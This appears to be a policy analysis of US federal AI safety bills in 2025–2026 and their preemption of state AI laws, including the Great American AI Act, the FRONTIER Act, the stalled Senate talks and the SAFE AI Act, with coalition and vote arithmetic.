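In a later essay, Leicht described the opposing strategy fairly. Because state laws were spreading and public concern was growing, the main safety groups expected the next offer to be better than the current one and thought they should defeat weak offers quickly. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that beat the 2025 ban.

People who hold this view argue that the alliance is needed to pass a federal law, not just to block a bad one. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to regulate technology companies, and few Democrats will vote for an AI bill that unions and child-safety groups oppose. Charlie Bullock made the same point in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) when he objected to broad preemption. He thought it made no political sense to displace popular child-safety laws in return for a bill with no child-safety provisions.

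The Senate arithmetic partly supports this argument. With 53 Republicans, supporters of a trade needed seven Democrats if every Republican voted yes, and one more for each Republican who refused. If Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins had all objected to the preemption section, as they did to the 2025 ban, supporters would have needed 11 Democrats.

Leicht's plan depends on unions and child-safety groups having been surplus partners, meaning that 11 Democratic senators would have accepted preemption over the groups' objections. His critics' plan depends on too few Democrats accepting it over those objections, which would make the groups necessary. Neither side has published a count of senators that would settle the question.

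Opponents of the trade also value the state laws themselves. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Bullock was more concerned about future laws than existing ones. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and they may pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. A federal law that blocked them could leave the country with rules written for the models of 2026.

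But Bullock thought a federal system could be much better than the existing state laws. Under Illinois's law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and no state agency has explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to cause the least trouble. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short safety plan in general terms. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could deal with both problems.

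### A strong draft with broad preemption

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published their Great American AI Act, which went much further than Ball's proposal. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that she decided to support the bill after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

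The draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and made it something close to a regulator. The center could have licensed auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest, and the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for companies' safety plans. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, the draft displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office emphasised the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock expected courts to read the phrase more broadly. He cited a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling certain meat. The Court decided that the ban worked as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to make. By the same reasoning, a state law on how chatbots talk to children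 might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

Safety groups rejected the draft almost at once. ARI had begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against preemption before she published it. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that it did not justify overriding the states. Leicht complained that ARI's advertisements ignored the bill's safety provisions and that one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

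Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption section. He predicted that most safety groups, and probably some child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state laws on the same risks it regulated.

The bill the safety groups opposed was not about to pass. It had six sponsors, and neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have the support of their party's leaders. Leicht agreed that it would almost certainly have failed even without the groups' opposition.

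### What narrower preemption changed

In July, after seven weeks of revisions, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Commerce Department part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, which tested Bullock's prediction. According to BillTrack50's summary, the act would displace state laws that impose new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but would leave states free to protect consumers and children.

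Some critics changed their minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because of its preemption section, now backed the bill. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* attributes this change to the narrower preemption. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new version "meaningfully better" but said important problems remained. Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for".

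These reactions suggest that the alliance could make a deal. Many of its members had objected to giving up state laws on their own issues, and the July bill no longer required this. A child-safety group might not campaign for the FRONTIER Act, but it had less reason to oppose it. The alliance was a much bigger obstacle to the trade Leicht had first proposed, which required preemption to be broader than the safety rules.

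The industry remained open to the bill after its preemption provisions were narrowed. TechNet, a technology trade group, welcomed the bill without endorsing it. The Alliance for a Better Future, which spent money on Republican Senate candidates that autumn, praised the bill's focus on a few large developers. Companies had apparently been willing to consider less preemption than the June draft contained, although these statements don't show that they would have lobbied for the bill.

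Some terms got worse, however. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the new version had no end date. Preemption would also take effect immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. ARI also criticised the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

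The regulator was weaker too. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the new Under Secretary's office would probably have fewer resources than the June draft had promised. The critique also said that the Under Secretary could raise the coverage threshold but not lower it, which would be a problem if smaller models became dangerous.

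How much the missing end date matters depends on when a group expects the greatest danger. Suppose a safety group values the federal rules at 60 and the state frontier laws they displace at 20, and expects states to add protections worth another 4 each year. The group would be better off under the federal law for ten years, but after that the lost state laws would be worth more. A group that expects the crucial period to come before 2036 might accept that, while one that thinks the risks will grow for decades would want an end date, since Congress may not strengthen the law.

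The revision won endorsements from more organisations but, at first, no new sponsors in Congress. The six representatives named in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) are the same six who released the June draft. Other members may have been waiting for their leaders, or reluctant to put their names to an AI bill before an election.

### The Senate talks stall

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were in a much better position to pass legislation. Cruz chaired the committee, and Thune could schedule a vote. Klobuchar could offer her own vote and help find the other Democrats needed to reach 60.

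The negotiators planned a duty to prevent catastrophes and a power to block unsafe releases. These measures went well beyond the light testing that Leicht had named as a minimum a year earlier, though Stan reports that companies could have challenged a block in federal court. The negotiators published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws the bill would override in return.

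According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. ARI had taken a similar position earlier in the year, when Carson responded to a different bill, by Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, by saying that any national framework had to start with mandatory testing. If Stan is right, the two parties disagreed about more than preemption, and the safety alliance's refusal to trade it cannot fully explain the delay.

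The talks soon stalled. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By the next day they were disagreeing again about how far to go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described a standstill. Cruz said that any committee vote "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the election and the start of the new Congress on January 3.

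Any bill the three senators agreed on would have needed President Trump's signature, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. His administration had also restricted a model without a new law in June, by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Bullock saw that episode as a strong argument for legislation, because the government had improvised and the company had no proper way to contest the decision. A president may instead prefer to keep a power that Congress has not limited.

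Preemption was probably more useful for winning Trump's signature than for winning Senate votes. The White House had repeatedly sought preemption but had shown little interest in binding safety rules. Safety groups that ruled out preemption needed either another reason for Trump to sign or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Offers after the talks

In October, Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The bill would still have displaced some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise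 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The leaked bill gives reason to doubt that every offer would be better than the last. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and Illinois's audit law, so it was one of the developers most likely to accept strong federal rules. Yet its October terms were worse for safety groups than the FRONTIER Act's. Weaker terms might have won Republican votes or reduced opposition from other companies, but there is no public evidence that they did.

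After Democrats won control of Congress in November, Trahan revised her bill so that stronger state laws could stay in force. On November 19, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs wrote with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would also make federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

Both proposals give ARI and its allies most of what they had asked for on preemption, and remove the preemption Obernolte had spent months trying to get. Maloy's involvement suggests that some Republicans can support federal safety rules without it, perhaps because they want to protect their own states' laws. But the involvement of one representative is not much evidence about support in the Senate.

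### Better terms and the chance of passing

| Date | Proposal | Federal safety rules | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cruz's ban | None | Most laws regulating AI models, for up to ten years |
| Autumn 2025 | Ball's draft | Published safety plans and model specifications | New laws on four subjects, for three years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors and a funded regulator | Laws on AI development, for three years |
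| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Similar duties and a power to suspend models, but a weaker regulator | Laws on catastrophic risk, with no end date |
| September 2026 | Senate talks | A duty to prevent catastrophes and a power to block models | State AI laws, with the scope unpublished |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Unlicensed evaluators and a power to block models through a court | Some state laws |
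| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | Safety plans, incident reports and an emergency power to stop models | None that go further than federal law |

On paper, safety groups gained by waiting. A group that accepted Ball's terms in 2025 would have got published safety plans. A year later, members of both parties were proposing government powers to stop a dangerous model. Leicht seems to have been wrong when he wrote that neither warning signs nor public pressure would be enough to move frontier safety up the agenda.

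The alliance's strategy was not the only cause. Trahan credited the Mythos announcement, and Bullock thought it had changed how senior officials talked about AI. If more capable models persuaded lawmakers to take the risks seriously, the terms might have improved even if safety groups had been friendlier to early offers. But a deal in 2025 could have made it harder to act on that concern, because many lawmakers would have considered the subject closed.

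Holding out also protected the states' ability to act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted its audit law the following July. Ball's freeze on new disclosure laws could well have blocked large parts of both. The two laws leave safety groups with more to fall back on if Congress does nothing.

There is much less evidence that waiting made a federal law more likely. None of the proposals in the table had become law by early December 2026. The strongest terms came either from negotiators who could not agree or from representatives who did not have the votes, so safety groups could not simply accept them.

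Suppose a group values the July bill at 60 and a version that keeps stronger state laws at 90. If the July bill had a 10% chance of becoming law, its expected value was 6. The later version needs at least a 6.7% chance to match that, before allowing for the extra delay. If dropping preemption halves the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 4.5. If the election has raised the chance to 15%, the expected value rises to 13.5, and waiting was clearly right.

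Which of these is closer depends mainly on Republicans. Democrats will control the committees and the floor schedule in 2027, so Cruz will no longer be able to block a committee vote on a bill. But their Senate majority is well short of 60. With 51 seats, for example, they would need nine Republicans as well as Trump's signature. Unions and child-safety groups can help keep Democrats united but may have little influence over those Republicans.

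### The cost of partners who rule out a deal

An alliance in which every member can veto a compromise can block a proposal more easily than it can agree on one. Suppose ten groups each have a 95% chance of opposing a sweeping ban on state laws and a 70% chance of accepting a particular compromise. If they decide independently, all ten will oppose the ban about 60% of the time but accept the compromise only about 3% of the time. Real groups influence one another, so the gap may be smaller, but it helps explain how the alliance that beat Cruz's ban could struggle to agree on a replacement.

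A member can always leave, but leaving also carries risks. A safety group that accepted preemption over its partners' objections might get its federal rules, then have no allies when the industry tried to weaken those rules. If the deal failed, the group would have lost its allies and gained nothing. It should therefore weigh the help it expects to lose in later fights before accepting a deal.

Leicht proposed having more safety organisations with different commitments. Some could stay close to unions and child-safety groups, while others negotiated with Republicans who would never work with that alliance. This would let a campaign explore a trade without first getting every partner's approval. But it could also let lawmakers choose whichever safety group accepted the weakest terms and cite its support against the rest. Leicht accepted that some conflict would follow but thought it was worthwhile,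 because no one yet knew which policy was best.

The alliance could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on which concessions are acceptable. The July revision suggests a starting point, which is that federal law could displace a state rule only if it regulates the same risk at least as strictly and the federal system is already working. Child-safety groups would keep their laws, and safety groups could still offer companies a single set of audits and incident reports. This is less preemption than the White House has wanted, so Trump might not sign it, but Republican senators would have something to ask for other than weaker safety rules.
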